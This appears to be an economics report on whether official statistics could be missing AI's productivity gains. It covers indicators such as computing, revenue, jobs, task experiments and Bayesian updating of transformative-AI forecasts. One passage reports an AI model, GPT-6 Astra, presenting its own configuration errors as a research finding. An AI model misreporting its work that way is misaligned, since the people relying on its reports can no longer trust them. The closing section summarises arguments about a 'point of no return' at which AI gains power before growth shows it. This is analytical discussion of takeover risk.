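The negative entry for waste is based on Korinek and McKelvey's figures for spending on computing to train models, which rose from $45 billion in 2024 to $110 billion in 2025, an increase of about 0.2% of GDP. If a quarter of the increase went on failed training runs or higher prices for the same work, that quarter would have added a little under 0.1 percentage points to growth in business output without producing anything useful.

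The welfare column stays separate because a growth threshold concerns production. Byrne and colleagues treat free websites the same way. They cite an estimate that the growing value of free digital services was equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of business productivity growth a year between 2002 and 2011. But people produced most of that value with their own leisure time, so it would not belong in business output even if it were measured perfectly.

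The accounts could therefore be missing between 0.1 and about 0.9 points of growth because of AI, and half a point is a reasonable central guess. A forecaster working with GDP growth should allow up to another 0.1 points for government services.

Most of the entries depend on how useful AI is, so they will tend to be high or low together. If coding tools save programmers little time and chatbots barely improve the quality of advice, the accounts miss little. A forecaster can't assume both that AI's gains are small and that the accounts miss 0.9 points of them without being inconsistent.

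### Which gains could stay hidden

This range can be compared with three possible effects of AI. The last assumes that the economy would otherwise grow by 2.5% a year.

| AI's true effect on annual growth | Most that could stay hidden | Least that would show |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 points | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| 17.5 points, for total growth of 20% | 0.85 | 16.65 |

Published productivity growth could stay on its old trend even if AI were adding half a percentage point to actual growth. That gain would be larger than the error most price indexes have ever introduced into measured growth.

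At least half of a two-point gain would show up in published growth in output per hour. If everything else had stayed on the 2007–2019 trend of 1.5%, published growth would be at least 2.65%. The actual figure is 2.1%, or perhaps 2.4% after the latest revision to GDP. A bad year elsewhere in the economy could explain a shortfall this small, so output per hour alone does not rule out a two-point gain.

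TFP is stronger evidence against it. Luck reports in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that the San Francisco Fed's utilisation-adjusted TFP series grew by only 0.07% over the four quarters to the first quarter of 2026. If AI had added two percentage points to TFP growth and the accounts had missed 0.85 of them, everything else would have had to reduce TFP by more than 1% in a year. The series is noisy, but a fall of that size would need its own explanation.

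Growth of 20% could not stay hidden, because the national accounts would have to omit about $5 trillion of new output in a single year. That is more than the amount of missing output that Syverson's tests ruled out for a decade.

These limits apply to AI at roughly its present level of use, and they would loosen if AI became much better at research. In-house software, custom software and research make up about 5% of business output. If AI tripled what programmers and researchers produced in a year for the same money, true business output would be about 10% higher, but hardly any of the increase would show up in measured output at first.

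That calculation generously values every extra program and discovery as highly as the earlier ones. If no better or cheaper products appeared after several years, it would be hard to argue that the economy had really grown by 10%.

### Whether AI could break the pattern

Korinek and McKelvey argue that AI could eventually be different because it could replace human labour. Better chips made workers more productive, and free websites made leisure more enjoyable, but both still depended on people's time. This limited the size of the gains, and so the size of any error in measuring them. The limit would no longer hold if AI, and later robots, could do most jobs without people.

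They also expect AI prices to behave differently at that point. Buyers now compare an AI model with last year's models, and competition very quickly pushes down the price of a given level of ability. If AI could do a whole job, buyers would compare it with a worker's wage. Suppose a company pays an employee $60,000 a year and could get the same work from $5,000 of computing. As long as computing was scarce, companies would bid up the price of that computing, perhaps a long way towards $60,000. AI's output would then grow in money terms too, and Korinek and McKelvey suggest that it could start to show up in GDP quite suddenly.

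This part of the argument makes it less likely that AI output will stay hidden permanently. It is hardest to see in the accounts while its price is collapsing, and should become easier to see once AI competes directly with paid workers.

Replacing labour would also show up in data on hours, wages and profits. Suppose an insurer pays 1,000 claims handlers $80 million a year, and AI starts doing half of their work. If the insurer cuts 500 jobs, it has $40 million to pay its AI supplier, keep as profit or pass on to customers through lower premiums. Payroll records show the job cuts, and company accounts or customers' spending show where the money went. If the 500 people find other work, what they produce appears in their new employers' sales.

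The gain can go unmeasured if the insurer keeps all 1,000 people and gives them work that the accounts don't count, such as training, reorganising or making decisions more carefully. But by the earlier estimate, hiding each point of growth this way takes 1% to 2% of all paid hours. Hiding 17.5 points would mean moving between a sixth and a third of all paid work into uncounted activities in a single year.

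When workers are replaced in government offices, or in law firms whose price index follows their hourly rates, productivity figures can still fail to show it, but the fall in hours worked is visible.

Hours, wages and profits are less useful for showing that AI was responsible. Syverson found that employees' share of American income fell by 1.8 percentage points between 2004 and 2015, well before generative AI could have replaced workers.

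## Choosing indicators that avoid the measurement problem

Published output per hour can't distinguish an economy in which AI adds nothing to growth from one in which it adds half a point that the accounts miss. Other data can help, provided they don't have the same faults. An indicator is useful here if it meets four conditions:

- it needs no deflator for services, so a faulty price index can't distort it;
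- it arrives within weeks or a few months;
- it responds to people using AI in their work, not only to what AI can do;
- companies and survey respondents can't easily inflate it.

| Indicator | No services deflator | Quick | Responds to use | Hard to inflate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, for comparison | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI chips and computing | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Data-centre electricity | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
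| Benchmarks of task length | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Tests on an employer's real work | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Census survey of businesses | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Surveys of workers | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Tokens, or an index based on them | Yes | Yes, if AI companies share data | Yes | No |
| AI companies' revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Hours and jobs in exposed occupations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
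| Labour's share of income | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Profits | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Output in physical units | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Real interest rates | Almost | Yes | No | Yes |

The scores are judgements. Only hours and jobs in exposed occupations (those with many tasks that AI could do) meet all four conditions. Output in physical units is the most direct test for hidden gains, because a hidden gain is extra output that the accounts fail to record. Computing and capability would grow quickly whether the gains were hidden, delayed or small, so they would be most informative if they stopped growing.

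### Chips, computing and electricity

AI needs a lot of computing to do a lot of work. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the United States had computing capacity equivalent to 10.7 million H100 chips in 2025, about three times as much as in 2024. Large hidden gains would require growth of this kind, but a building boom that ran ahead of demand would also produce it.

Spending data are more up to date but also include spending unrelated to AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) recommend following three series together in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. The quarterly reports of the largest cloud companies include spending unrelated to AI and leave out data centres that the companies lease. The Census Bureau's construction figures cover the buildings but not the servers, which are worth more. BEA's figures for investment in computers cover servers but also ordinary office computers.

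Chip sales have similar problems. Highfill and colleagues point out that American trade statistics don't separate AI chips from other chips, and suggest using the financial reports of companies such as Nvidia. Those reports give sales in money terms, so a shortage that raises prices can look like growth in computing power.

Electricity use is a physical quantity that is hard to mismeasure. But a data centre uses power both to train models and to answer requests, and the AI work it does per kilowatt-hour keeps rising. Useful AI output could therefore grow quickly even if power use hardly changed.

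Investment can also show what AI companies expect. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* describes a calculation by Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter, who assumed that technology firms build data centres until another one would earn no profit. On that assumption, current spending implies that GDP will be 5 to 58 percentage points higher by 2030, depending on how large the AI sector becomes. That is roughly 1 to 12 points of extra growth a year over four years. The range is too wide to help much, and the companies may be wrong about their future profits.

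### What AI systems can do

The evaluation nonprofit METR publishes the best-known measure of AI capability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The Federal Reserve's data tables for *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026) give about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

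The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR's analysis treats human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For an estimate of 27 hours, the range would be 12 to 62 hours.

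The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's tasks are mostly in software, and many have answers that a computer can check. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on real work inside two AI companies. At a success rate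 of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. In October the two best models met 65% of that standard on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. A month later Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but no model fully met the standard on any task, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

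A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI saves 65% of the work, because someone has to catch its mistakes. In one test, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of its runs returned no answer, and it reported the failures as a finding about the models it was studying. If a report takes ten hours to write by hand, and an AI draft takes three hours to check and five to repair, the saving is two hours. Once the draft is good enough to use unchecked, the saving rises to nearly ten. Epoch has reached that point with simple charts, which it now partly automates.

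This is evidence that models can improve for years with little effect on output and then have a large effect within months. But Epoch is one small research organisation, and businesses with more routine work may see a large effect sooner.

### Who uses AI, and how much

Survey estimates of how many people and businesses use AI vary widely. The figures below come from Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), and Brookings.

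| Source and date | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September 2025 | Businesses using AI to produce goods or services | 10% |
| Census Bureau, end of 2025 | Businesses using AI for any purpose | 18% |
| Gallup, end of 2025 | Workers using AI daily or several times a week | 26% |
| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Workers using generative AI for work | 41% |
| Ramp, February 2026 | Customers of one payments company that pay for AI | 48% |
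| Survey of executives, published in 2026 | American firms using any AI-related technology | 78% |

The two Census figures differ mainly because the Bureau broadened its question in November 2025. A forecaster who joined the two series would see adoption nearly double within weeks.

The Census survey is still the best guide to how widely AI has spread, because it uses a representative sample and appears every two weeks. Only about 10–15% of the businesses that receive it respond, but they number in the tens of thousands. The share using AI rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the share averaged 40.7% over recent surveys among businesses with at least 250 employees.

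The survey also asks businesses whether they plan to use AI, and their answers have become a fairly good forecast of actual use. Slightly over 20% said in late 2025 that they expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to the trade publication TechInformed. Payment records suggest wider use. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September, but these records appear to come from Ramp, whose customers are not typical of American businesses.

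These surveys don't show whether people use AI enough to raise output much. A company counts as a user in the Census survey if one person asked a chatbot one question in the past two weeks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they got done in that time, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%.

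Survey questions about time saved come closer to what a forecaster needs. Goldschlag cites a late-2024 survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming in which generative AI saved 1.4% of all working hours. If workers had used all that time to produce more, output would have been about 1.4% higher than without AI. For AI to keep adding two percentage points to annual growth, the share of hours saved would have to rise by about two percentage points a year. But these are workers' own estimates, and some of the saved time may go into longer breaks.

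Surveys of executives also help test the claim that gains are hidden. A faulty price index can mislead statisticians, but managers should notice if their staff handle many more cases. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, about nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firms' productivity over the previous three years. Executives in the survey expected AI to add 1.4% over the next three, or just under half a percentage point a year. Baslandze and colleagues' survey found more perceived gains, so the question isn't settled, but neither survey suggests that managers know of a boom that statisticians have missed.

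### Tokens and the proposed AI intensity index

AI companies already record how many tokens their models process, and the total reflects both how many people use AI and how heavily they use it. Brookings proposes turning these records into an AI intensity index. Companies would convert text, images and other output into a common unit, the normalized token equivalent, and report totals by industry and region without identifying customers. The US standards agency, NIST, would set the rules for counting.

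The index would help compare industries. If output per hour jumped in insurance just as insurers began using far more AI, AI would be a more likely cause than a burst of demand. But fast-growing firms also buy more of everything, so it would matter whether AI use or output rose first. An industry with heavy AI use, unchanged staff and flat measured output would be a good place to look for hidden gains.

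Token counts can rise even when AI does no more useful work. By Korinek and McKelvey's figures, the number of tokens models use per answer grows about 2.2-fold each year. An agent that fails at a task and retries it ten times uses more tokens than one that succeeds at once, and a page of junk advertising counts as much as a page of legal analysis. If managers rewarded staff for using AI, the totals would become even less meaningful. The index is still a proposal, and it depends on competing companies agreeing to share their data.

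### AI companies' revenue

Revenue doesn't need a quality adjustment. If an accounting firm renews a $50,000 AI contract, its managers presumably think the service is worth at least $50,000, whatever has happened to benchmark scores or the price per token. AI revenue from buyers outside the industry is therefore a rough minimum for what those buyers expect to gain from AI.

If AI added two percentage points to American productivity growth in one year and the statistics missed it, the hidden gain would be worth about $600 billion. In 2024, revenue from consumer AI was only about 7% of its total benefit, measured as revenue plus consumer surplus, and users kept the rest. If businesses kept as large a share, AI companies would still have to collect about $40 billion more than the year before. A hidden gain of that size would be hard to believe if their revenue rose by only $5 billion, while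 a $40 billion rise would make it possible but wouldn't show that it had happened, since companies also pay for trials and tools that disappoint them.

The available totals for 2025 are too rough for this test. The $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue leaves out business customers, and Korinek and McKelvey's $164.4 billion for American AI services is not a sales figure.

Adding up the revenue of AI companies can also count the same money several times. Suppose the accounting firm pays $100 for an AI assistant. The assistant's maker pays $60 of that to a model developer, which pays $40 to a cloud company. Together the three companies report $200 of revenue, but customers outside the industry paid only $100. Sales to start-ups that are spending investors' money are also a weak indicator, because they reflect what investors hope for rather than what users have gained.

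Revenue can also understate how much customers use AI. If competition cuts prices faster than use grows, revenue falls even as customers get more work done. A forecaster should treat strong revenue growth as evidence of use, but be slower to treat weak growth as evidence against it.

### Jobs and hours

When AI replaces workers, as in the earlier insurer example, payroll data show the lost hours even if the accounts omit the gain. To add two percentage points to annual growth in output per hour this way, AI would have to free about 2% of all working hours each year. Many displaced workers would find other jobs, so total employment might not fall, but the mix of occupations would change quickly.

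Gimbel and colleagues have so far found no significant change in how workers are distributed across occupations, according to Goldschlag. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) reports that in a Census supplement covering November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. These answers don't show how many jobs each firm added or cut, so a few large employers could affect total employment more than the percentages suggest.

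Young workers may be an exception. Using payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to others, and in August 2026 they put the gap at 19%. But Goldschlag cites two studies that found the decline in exposed jobs began before ChatGPT was released, and a third that found working from home predicted the fall in early-career hiring better than AI did.

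Even a clear effect on young workers' employment would be weak evidence about productivity. A firm may stop hiring junior staff because AI already does their work, or because it expects AI to do it. The effect is also hard to measure, because the household survey behind the official unemployment rate covers about 65,000 households, too few to track a group such as young programmers. Researchers therefore depend on data from private payroll companies, whose clients are not a random sample of employers.

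Steady employment can't rule out hidden gains either, since staff may use the saved time for work that the accounts don't count. Jobs data are best at detecting gains that replace labour, which are also the gains that would matter most for explosive growth.

### Income shares, profits and interest rates

If AI took over 2% of paid work in a year, and AI suppliers and firms' owners kept all the savings, employees' share of GDP would fall by about one percentage point, from roughly half. In the period Syverson studied, before generative AI, a fall of that size took about six years. A drop of a point a year for several years would therefore be unusual, but AI might not be the cause, because higher rents, weaker competition or a boom in oil prices can also move income from workers to owners. And if competition forced firms to pass the savings from AI on to customers, employees' share might hardly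 change.

Profits can reveal savings that a price index misses, because they are measured in money terms. Forecasters should look at firms that use AI rather than firms that sell it, since a chipmaker's record profits are a cost to its customers. The little evidence from users is discouraging. In Kikuchi's study, American banks that reported using generative AI became less profitable relative to others, though rising interest rates may explain this. Profits also depend on accounting choices. If a company assumes its AI servers will last six years but they become obsolete in three, it overstates its early profits.

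Real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation, show what investors expect. In a standard economic model,

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × expected growth in consumption)

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must pay them higher interest. If relative risk aversion is one, each extra percentage point of growth that people are sure of raises the real interest rate by one point. If investors saw a 10% chance of 20% annual growth throughout the next decade, and otherwise expected 2%, the ten-year real rate should be about 0.9 percentage points higher than if they were sure of 2%.

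The usual measure of real interest rates is the yield on government bonds whose payments are linked to consumer prices. The consumer price index includes services, so it may be mismeasured, but an error of a few tenths of a percentage point would matter little beside the rise in real rates that explosive growth implies. A larger problem is that real rates also respond to other things, including government deficits, central banks and AI companies' borrowing to build data centres. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may also save more, which pushes rates down. If investors are well informed, real rates can help forecasters distinguish delayed gains from small ones, but they provide almost no evidence about whether gains have already arrived.

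### Output in physical units

A forecaster can look for hidden gains directly by counting what people produce per hour, such as insurance claims settled, loan applications decided, or support calls resolved. If these counts rose much faster than published output per hour in the same industries, the accounts would be missing some output. BLS already uses counts like these to measure banks' output, but few other services publish them. Many of the best figures come from experiments inside companies.

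Soto and colleagues cite two such studies. One, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, describes a trial of 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large manufacturer. The companies gave a random selection of these developers access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks, measured by the code changes they submitted, and less experienced developers gained most. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly have been from 6% to 46%.

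Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's *Generative AI at Work* (2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour with it. The company didn't assign the tool at random, but it gave agents access at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with others who were still waiting.

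Both studies used tools that are now several generations old. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Changing models therefore made them 1.8 times as fast, on top of any speed-up the older model already provided. The study was a pilot with a single task that suits AI well, so it is better evidence about AI research than about office work in general.

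Counts can mislead because the units can change in size or quality. Developers with an AI assistant may submit smaller or worse code changes, and a support agent who closes a call quickly may leave the customer to ring again. Researchers running an experiment can check for this by tracking errors and repeat calls, but national counts usually can't be checked this way.

### Why task gains don't multiply up to GDP

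A 15% gain in customer support doesn't mean that AI can raise GDP by 15%. The gain applies only to suitable tasks, only where people use AI, and only to the part of national income that pays for labour. Goldschlag cites an estimate that AI could automate about 25% of work tasks. If about 26% of workers use AI often and labour receives half of income, the effect on output is roughly

15% × 0.25 × 0.26 × 0.5 = 0.5%

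That is a one-time gain, and spread over three years it would add less than 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. The estimate is probably somewhat low, because frequent users tend to work in jobs with more tasks suited to AI. If people used AI for every suitable task, the one-time gain would be about 1.9%.

The other tasks in a job limit the gain too. Suppose a researcher spends a quarter of the week on tasks that AI makes 1.8 times as fast. That saves 11% of the week, so the researcher can do about 12.5% more in total. Similarly, if a firm's programmers write code faster but its testers don't speed up, untested code piles up and customers get little that is new.

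Some gains to one firm are losses to another. A company that uses AI to write better sales proposals may win contracts from its rivals without the economy producing anything more. An experiment inside that company would count all the extra contracts as a gain.

Experiments could also understate the effect. They usually hold the job fixed and run only for months, so they miss new products, reorganised firms and discoveries that other companies build on. Economists expect these changes to produce many of the largest gains from a general purpose technology. Soto and colleagues find that productivity grows faster in sectors more exposed to AI, but that the difference has been fairly stable over time, which suggests that task-level gains aren't yet raising sector productivity much.

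### What AI satellite accounts would add

An AI satellite account would give forecasters better figures for the money spent on AI. Once BEA had separated AI from other chips, software and research, it could calculate AI's value added, employment and pay by industry, as Highfill and colleagues describe. BEA built its digital economy account in the same way and estimated that sector at 10.0% of GDP in 2022.

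Such an account would remove the double counting in company revenue by subtracting what AI companies buy from one another. It could also show how much AI goes to households, exports and other industries. But it would measure the production of AI, not what customers do with it, so the law firm's extra cases would still be as hard to see. Brookings wants the accounts to also record each industry's purchases of AI services, and wants time-use surveys to measure how much time AI saves people at home.

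BEA staff have not yet decided what counts as AI production, for example whether to include data centre construction. The experimental statistics Arora promised for this year would be a first step. The National Science Foundation asked companies about AI research in 2019, and 2,590 reported some spending, but it has not asked consistently since. The Census Bureau's annual economic survey for 2025 includes a question on AI expenses, but only the 2023 results were available by mid-2026, so the first answers may not appear until 2027 or later.

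Highfill and colleagues expect new government data collections to take many years to produce usable figures. Universities and private groups can move faster, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) began appearing in June. For now, forecasters will have to rely on surveys, company reports and private payroll data.

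## Revising a transformative AI forecast after a weak productivity figure

A forecaster now has a published figure of 2.1%, a range for the growth that the accounts could be missing, and some indicators that avoid their faults. Bayes' rule shows how far a new figure should move a forecast:

odds after the figure = odds before it × likelihood ratio

To use the rule, the forecaster writes down rival hypotheses about how much AI adds to growth today. The forecaster then predicts the published growth rate under each hypothesis by taking the total growth it implies and subtracting the part the accounts would miss. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the actual published figure under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another.

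### Calculating the likelihood ratio

Suppose AI adds either 0.2 or 2 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. The earlier trend was 1.5%, so if the accounts miss nothing they should show 1.7% with the small gain and 3.5% with the large one. Growth also varies from year to year for other reasons. If that noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, growth will be within a point of its expected value in about two years out of three. The probability of a figure x is then proportional to

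exp(−(x − m)² / 2σ²)

where m is the growth that the hypothesis predicts and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

The published 2.1% is 0.4 points above the prediction for the small gain, which gives a relative likelihood of exp(−0.08), or 0.92. It is 1.4 points below the prediction for the large gain, which gives exp(−0.98), or 0.38. The figure is therefore about 2.5 times as likely under the small gain as under the large one.

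If the accounts would hide 0.5 points of the large gain, that hypothesis predicts 3.0% instead of 3.5%. The actual figure is then only 0.9 points too low, and the ratio falls to 1.4 to 1. Other assumptions give these ratios in favour of the small gain:

| Standard deviation of yearly noise | Nothing hidden | 0.5 points hidden | 0.85 points hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 37 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
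| 1 point | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 1.5 points | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The assumption about noise matters as much as the assumption about hidden growth. Half a percentage point of noise is too little, because it has to cover data revisions and uncertainty about the trend as well as the business cycle. With one point of noise, a single year's figure is only modest evidence, even for a forecaster who thinks the national accounts miss nothing.

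Small changes in the inputs also matter. If the November revision to GDP raises productivity growth to 2.4%, the ratio with nothing hidden falls from 2.5 to 1.4, and with half a point hidden the revised figure slightly favours the large gain. Using the current business cycle's average of 2.2% as the trend instead raises the ratio to 8.7 with nothing hidden and 3.4 with half a point hidden, but that average could already include some of AI's contribution.

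A forecaster who is unsure how much is hidden should average the probabilities across the possible cases rather than pick the most convenient one. If the hidden amount is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 0.85 points, the large gain averages 0.63 on the scale above, and the ratio is about 1.5.

Suppose a forecaster had given the large gain a 30% chance. The figure lowers this to 15% if nothing is hidden and to 24% if half a point is hidden. With half a point hidden, someone who began at 80% would still be at 74%, and someone who began at 5% would be at about 4%. Different starting beliefs are therefore one reason people remain so far apart after seeing the same data. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that the two groups differ mainly in their starting beliefs, and notes that they stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground.

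More years of data would help. Three independent years of 2.1% growth would favour the small gain by 15 to 1 if mismeasurement hid nothing, and by 2.7 to 1 if it hid half a percentage point of growth every year. In practice the evidence would build up more slowly, because an error in the trend affects all three years in the same direction.

### Growth of 20% a year

If growth were 20% a year, neither mismeasurement in the accounts nor noise could explain the weak published figure. Even if the noise had a standard deviation of three points, the figure would be nearly six standard deviations too low. That gap is large enough to outweigh any reasonable starting belief in 20% growth.

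The AI economy is less than 1% of American GDP, and even Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound would bring total growth to only about 6%. Headlines about the AI industry can give a different impression, as when the newsletter Import AI reported their estimates under the line "The AI economy in the US is growing at 2,000% a year".

### Delay as a rival explanation

The choice between a small gain and a large one leaves out delay. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to three possibilities:

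| Hypothesis | AI's true contribution now | Published growth expected now | Chance before | Chance after a figure of 2.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 2 points, of which the accounts miss 0.5 | 3.0% | 33% | 27% |
| Delayed | 0.2 points, rising to 2 by 2031 | 1.7% | 33% | 37% |
| Small | 0.2 points, now and later | 1.7% | 33% | 37% |

A weak productivity figure makes hidden gains slightly less likely, and makes delayed gains and a small effect more likely by equal amounts. Forecasters cannot use it to tell whether AI's effect is delayed or small, however well statisticians measure output.

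Productivity figures for later years can help distinguish a delayed AI effect from a small one. If the statistics capture all of AI's gains by 2031, published growth that year should be 3.5% with a delayed effect and 1.7% with a small one. Either result would favour the matching explanation by 5 to 1.

This works only if the forecaster has said how long the delay will be. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), industry took 40 years to absorb electricity and 20 to absorb computers. If a forecaster gives the payoff only an even chance of showing up by 2031, a productivity figure of 1.7% that year would favour a small effect by about 1.7 to 1 instead of 5 to 1. But a longer delay implies less growth in the years that most forecasts cover.

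Forecasters can get some of the evidence before 2031. If reorganisation is delaying the productivity gains, companies that began to redesign their work in 2023 should be doing noticeably better than similar companies that began in 2025. If early adopters show no advantage after several years, this explanation is weaker.

AI Frontiers also reports an argument that AI could shorten its own delay by helping firms with compliance and regulatory approvals, which electricity could not do. But a hospital would still need insurers to pay for an AI diagnosis and courts to decide who is liable for a missed tumour.

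### Why current productivity is a poor guide to timing

Before using AI's effect on 2026 output to revise a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, a forecaster must estimate how likely a large gain that year would have been if transformative AI were coming soon.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to transformative AI by 2035, and thinks that if it does not come by then, there is a 3% chance that AI already adds two points to growth. The new forecast depends on the corresponding chance if it does come:

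| Chance of a two-point gain already, if transformative AI comes by 2035 | Revised forecast, nothing hidden | Revised forecast, 0.5 points hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29.1% | 29.6% |
| 50% | 23.5% | 27.1% |

If early productivity gains were unlikely even on the way to transformative AI, the weak figure should lower a forecaster's probability of transformative AI by less than one percentage point, and the accuracy of the national accounts makes little difference. Only forecasters who expected transformative AI to have large effects by now should revise their forecasts noticeably.

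Bottlenecks are a good reason to put the chance nearer 10% than 50%. In a simple case, every unit of output needs the same set of tasks, AI does some of them at no cost, and people move to the rest. If AI does a share s of the tasks, output is 1/(1 − s) times what it was before:

| Share of tasks AI already does | Output, compared with no AI | Extra output from automating another 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
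| 0% | 1 | 5% |
| 50% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 10 | 100% |

Automating another five percentage points of tasks raises productivity twenty times as much at the bottom of the table as at the top. Growth could therefore look ordinary for a long time in an economy on its way to explosive growth. An economy in which AI does half of all tasks at no cost is only twice as productive as one without AI, because people have to do the other half.

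Economists use the term "weak links" for tasks that hold back total output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the growth economist Charles Jones, who uses computing to show how much weak links can matter. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, "but you and I are not 100 million times more productive". American growth stayed near 2% over that period.

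Jones and the economist Christopher Tonetti also studied past automation and found that most growth came from using fast-improving machines for more tasks, and that better machines on the same tasks were not enough. On this evidence, a forecaster should pay more attention to how many new tasks AI takes over than to how much it improves at coding.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future and, as Coey (2026) reports in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, find that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might be detectable some time after 2100. Coey attributes the disagreement between economists and AI companies largely to how seriously each side takes weak links.

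### The dispute over GDP as a guide to timelines

Some forecasters think GDP would be a poor guide to AI timelines even if it were measured perfectly. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from AI capabilities, but they may depend on different capabilities and take different amounts of time, so either could come first.

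Kokotajlo gives several ways in which AI could bring political or military power before it raises economic growth. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day might be useful to a political faction long before AI is cheap enough to replace ordinary workers. Governments in a cold war might keep their best systems off the market. Raising world output means designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, which could take years longer than gaining such power.

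As a precedent, Kokotajlo points out that European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies by 1700, while world growth accelerated only around 1850. A reader replied that growth was already accelerating by 1700, and that national data would be a better guide than world output. Kokotajlo agreed that the most advanced countries would presumably accelerate first, but thought that most of the essay's points also held for their GDP.

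The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more direct objection. Christiano had proposed calling AI progress slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A doubling in four years is growth of about 19% a year, so forecasters would have clear warning from GDP. In a later review of the essay, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could put each generation to work in the months or years before a much better one appeared. Kokotajlo kept the original position but called it "lightly held".

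The record since 2020 has given Christiano's view little support, because AI has improved greatly while productivity growth has risen only slightly above its old trend. But his claim concerns the years just before a point of no return, and if that point is still far off, growth still has time to accelerate.

The essay also describes an argument several people had made to Kokotajlo, that anyone who gave even odds to transformative AI by 2032 should give nearly even odds to world growth of 8% by 2025. By that reasoning, 2025's ordinary growth should have sharply lowered everyone's forecasts. If Kokotajlo is right, it should have lowered them only slightly. Growth above 10% would still be strong evidence of transformative AI, since little else could cause it, but growth of 2% is much weaker evidence that transformative AI is far away.

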